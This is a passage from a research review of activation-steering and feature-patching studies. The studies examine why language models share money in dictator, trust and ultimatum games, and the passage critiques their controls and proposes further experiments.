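| 327 features tied to quick associations | 1.0 point |
| A random set of the other candidates, matched in size | 0.6 points |

The features tied to deliberate tasks thus account for more than a third of the 27-point difference. The reverse change, using the "generous" values with the "selfish" prompt, raised the gift in a similar pattern.

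Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness in the model may depend on processes that are active during deliberation, and compare this with the theory that people need self-control to override selfish impulses. But a feature could count as deliberate merely because it prepares a numerical answer such as "0" or "50", without any weighing of reasons. The deliberate features are most common in layers 21 to 26, closer to the output than the quick ones, which are most common in layers 13 to 20. The mathematics benchmark and the dictator prompt also both require numbers as answers.

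Zhang and colleagues sorted some of the candidate features by whether they made words about strategy or words about feelings more likely. Patching the strategy features, which promote words such as "zero", "minimal", "split" and "50", changed the gifts substantially, while patching the emotional features, which promote words such as "sad" and "hate", had little effect. About 90% of the emotional features were negative, and Zhang and colleagues speculate that the model's altruism may be linked to avoiding feelings such as guilt. But these features can't explain much of the giving, since patching them hardly changed it.

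The sorting is also rough, because a feature counts as self-interested if any of the ten words it promotes most is on a list that includes "small", "cannot" and "everything". The word "everything" could also describe a dictator giving away the whole sum.

### Carrying the effect into other games

Patching needs a matched pair of prompts, so Zhang and colleagues also built a steering vector that works with a neutral prompt. For each layer it is

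f = Σ Δᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and Δᵢ is its activity under "generous" minus its activity under "selfish". The feature with activities of 3 and 1 contributes twice its direction. Setting α to 1 adds the whole difference to the hidden state, and −1 subtracts it. Positive steering moved the model's gifts towards an even split, and negative steering moved them towards zero.

The same vector also changed how much the model gave in games that were not used to build it. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α at 1 and 2.8% with α at −1. Positive steering also raised contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game.

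Without steering, Llama sends 16.4% as a trustor but gives 46.4% as a dictator. This is odd, because a trustor's money triples on the way and some of it may come back. Whatever makes Llama share as a dictator evidently has much less influence when the prompt describes sending money that may return. Positive steering nearly closes the gap.

When Zhang and colleagues steered the model towards generosity, it demanded a higher minimum offer as an ultimatum responder. A responder that follows a rule of equal division should demand more, as people who make larger offers tend to do, whereas one that is merely obliging should accept less. The result would be good evidence for a learned norm, but the fairer answer was also the larger number in all of these games, so a vector that made "50" or larger numbers more likely would have produced the same results.

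Zhang and colleagues ran a placebo test to rule out that steering shifts all the numbers the model gives. They steered the model while it answered three trick questions, such as what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more. Steering hardly changed the answers. The vector therefore doesn't raise every number, but each question has one correct answer ($1 in the example), and 50 is not a plausible wrong answer to any of them. Asking the dictator how much it keeps would be more informative, because steering towards generosity should then lower the number.

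### A direction built from moral dilemmas

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, avoided this problem by building their vector from ordinary prose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as volunteering and helping coworkers. Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, answered each one under instructions that encouraged either altruism or self-interest. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers for altruism, and Sun and Zhang kept the pairs of answers whose ratings clearly differed. They averaged the hidden states at layer 20 of 28 over each whole answer, then computed the vector as the difference between the altruistic and self-interested averages.

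Without steering, Qwen gave $15 of $100 as a dictator, and at a steering strength of 3 it gave $55. In its explanations, the word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per answer at a strength of 3 and almost never without steering. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at a strength of −3.

The $55 gift is hyper-fair, but it does little to explain why models are generous by default. The altruistic instructions called for help "even when it involves personal sacrifice", so the vector may well push the model past an even split. Most of the instructions concerned what to recommend or advocate, so the vector came largely from the model's recommendations, yet it changed what the model did with its own money. That makes the result more interesting for the relation between judging and playing.

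Steering towards selfishness worked less well. Gifts fell slightly as the steering strength went down to −2, but they rose again beyond that in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. Part of the asymmetry arises because a $15 gift can fall by only $15 but can rise by $85. The later rise may be noise, because strong steering in either direction made the answers less coherent. Random amounts average about $50, so random answers would raise a low average gift.

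### Sounding forgiving and expecting kindness

Sun and Zhang also built a vector for forgiveness and tested it in situations where the other player had done something wrong or had a bad record. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers as more forgiving under positive steering, but some of the choices became less forgiving. In a trust game after a betrayal, the steered model tended to propose sending around $30 as a careful step toward "rebuilding confidence". The unsteered model more often expressed sympathy for the other player and mentioned the possible gains from investing.

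The mismatch may arise because the method averages over a whole answer, which captures how forgiving prose is worded, while the amount of money takes up only a word or two. The altruism vector had a milder version of this problem. In a game where the model had earlier cost the other player $100, raising the vector's strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism ratings but increased the compensation the model offered by only half. A researcher who judged these models by their explanations would overestimate the change in their behaviour.

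Another vector represents the expectation that *others* will be altruistic. Sun and Zhang made it from instructions to assume that people are generous or selfish, then reversed the games so that the model predicted how much the other player would give it instead of choosing a gift. The expectation vector changed these predictions more than the vector for the model's own altruism did, so the two are at least partly separate.

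Fully separating the two vectors' effects would also require showing that the expectation vector changes the model's own gifts less than the altruism vector does, but Sun and Zhang compare the vectors only on predictions. Kumar and colleagues' trained copies of OLMo provide some independent evidence that generosity and expectations can change separately. The prosocial copy sent an unfamiliar person about three times as much as the antisocial copy did ($3.40 against $1.10) but expected slightly less back.

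### Other models, with mixed results

Cook and colleagues steered four more models, with up to 27 billion parameters. They derived the steering vectors from currency-trading prompts that contrasted "a rationally optimizing agent" with "a fair and equitable agent", then applied them in the ordinary dictator game. Steering towards fairness moved gifts towards half, and steering towards optimising moved them towards zero. Even Gemma 3, which otherwise gave nothing, moved towards an even split at extreme steering strengths. The vectors work outside the scenario that produced them, but they still come from prompts telling the model how to behave.

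Ma (2025), in *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*, tried something more precise, which was to change how a single detail of a persona affects the gift. Llama 3.1 8B played dictators of different ages and genders who could pass on up to $20. Ma subtracted the average hidden state for men from the one for women, then removed the part that overlapped with other details. For a gender vector v and an age vector w, this leaves

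v − (v·w / w·w) w

If v is (3, 1) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 1), which has no component along the age direction. Ma kept only the part of the result along the direction from giving nothing to giving half, and added it to the hidden state at 31 layers and 61 strengths.

In 320 of the 1,891 combinations (17%), gender had a statistically significant effect on whether the model gave anything. In 315 of these, women gave more often, even when Ma steered away from "female". The strength of the steering was almost uncorrelated with the size of the gender effect.

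These results are close to what one would expect if steering did not change the gender effect. Without steering, the estimated effect was 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.19. If the true effect is that size, about a fifth of repeated experiments will give a significant result, and nearly all of those will show women giving more. There is also little reason to expect the method to work, since it pushes male and female characters in the same way. That could change how often both give, but it shouldn't change the difference between them much.

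Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, used the much larger Llama 3.3 70B as an ultimatum responder. They trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a trait from the model's hidden state, by labelling accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism", and then steered the model along the probe's direction. Zhang and colleagues' generous direction made a responder demand more, so the two studies apply the same label to opposite behaviour. Fan and colleagues also varied the size of the offer in the training examples. Since responders mostly accept large offers, the probe may have learned to detect large offers instead of altruistic players.

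A single fixed direction may also be too crude for some traits. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trained an intervention whose effect varies with the prompt, and used it to steer six small models towards emotions such as anger and sadness. It compared the changes in dictator gifts, ultimatum offers and acceptance rates with the changes these emotions produce in people. The models scored between 15 and 22 out of 30 for agreement with people, where random changes up or down would score about 15.

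### A fairness rule or obedience to a word

Zhang and colleagues' features come from prompts that differ only in a trait word. The features may therefore represent the instruction to be generous or selfish, and have little to do with why the model gives 46.4% when the prompt mentions neither trait. Adding their steering vector to a neutral prompt might be roughly equivalent to adding the word. The eight variations don't rule this out, because they all contain a trait word.

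Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, gave 14 models pairs of short phrases, with and without the word "morally" at the end. The autoencoder features that seemed to represent morality responded mostly to that word and much less to what the phrase was about.

Liga and colleagues also studied attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier in the text. The heads that influenced moral verdicts mattered almost as much for verdicts on rudeness, imprudence, ugliness and poor reasoning. This held for both base models and their aligned versions, so the mechanism for judging conduct probably develops before assistant training, as the learned-norm hypothesis would suggest. But they tested only verdicts, and models may learn their habits of giving later.

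Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sun and Zhang asked a steered model to judge somebody else's split, so we don't know whether the same feature drives both a model's judgments and its own giving. Testing this would require two new directions in the model's hidden states. To find the gift direction, researchers would ask the player question in many neutral wordings and contrast those where the model gives half with those where it gives little. Repeating one prompt would not work, because the hidden state before the answer is the same whatever number the model then picks. To find the verdict direction, they would ask the model to judge other people's splits and contrast the questions where it calls the split appropriate with those where it calls the split inappropriate.

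The researcher would then steer along each direction and ask both questions in separate conversations:

| Steering along | If one fairness rule drives both | If giving is a separate habit |
|---|---|---|
| the gift direction | gifts and verdicts both change | only gifts change |
| the verdict direction | gifts and verdicts both change | only verdicts change |

Researchers should measure a model's verdict on fairness as its rating of an even split minus its rating of keeping everything. Suppose the model rates these at 0.9 and −0.9, a difference of 1.8. If steering shrinks the difference to 0.5, the model's view of fairness has changed. If steering lowers both ratings by 0.1, it leaves the difference at 1.8, and the model has only become more negative.

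Some of the games should have a fair answer other than half, so that a direction that only promotes the number 50 isn't mistaken for a fairness rule. It would also help to build a direction from an irrelevant contrast in pleasantness, such as "cheerful" and "gloomy" decision makers, and check that it changes gifts less. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) includes a control of this kind for moral choices. In 14 of 16 comparisons at the same strength, a moral direction changed the probability of the moral choice more than a favourable but morally irrelevant one did.

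Zhang and colleagues showed that changing the features they studied is enough to change the gift, but the default gift may not depend on those features. Removing them under a neutral prompt would test this. If the gift stays at its default of 46%, something else produces it.

A larger model would be a better subject, since Llama 3.1 8B miscalculated the final payoffs in 43% of Ma's unsteered games. The researcher should also repeat the test on the base version of whichever model is used, with each question rewritten as a passage to complete. If the gift direction already works in the base model, assistant training did not create it.
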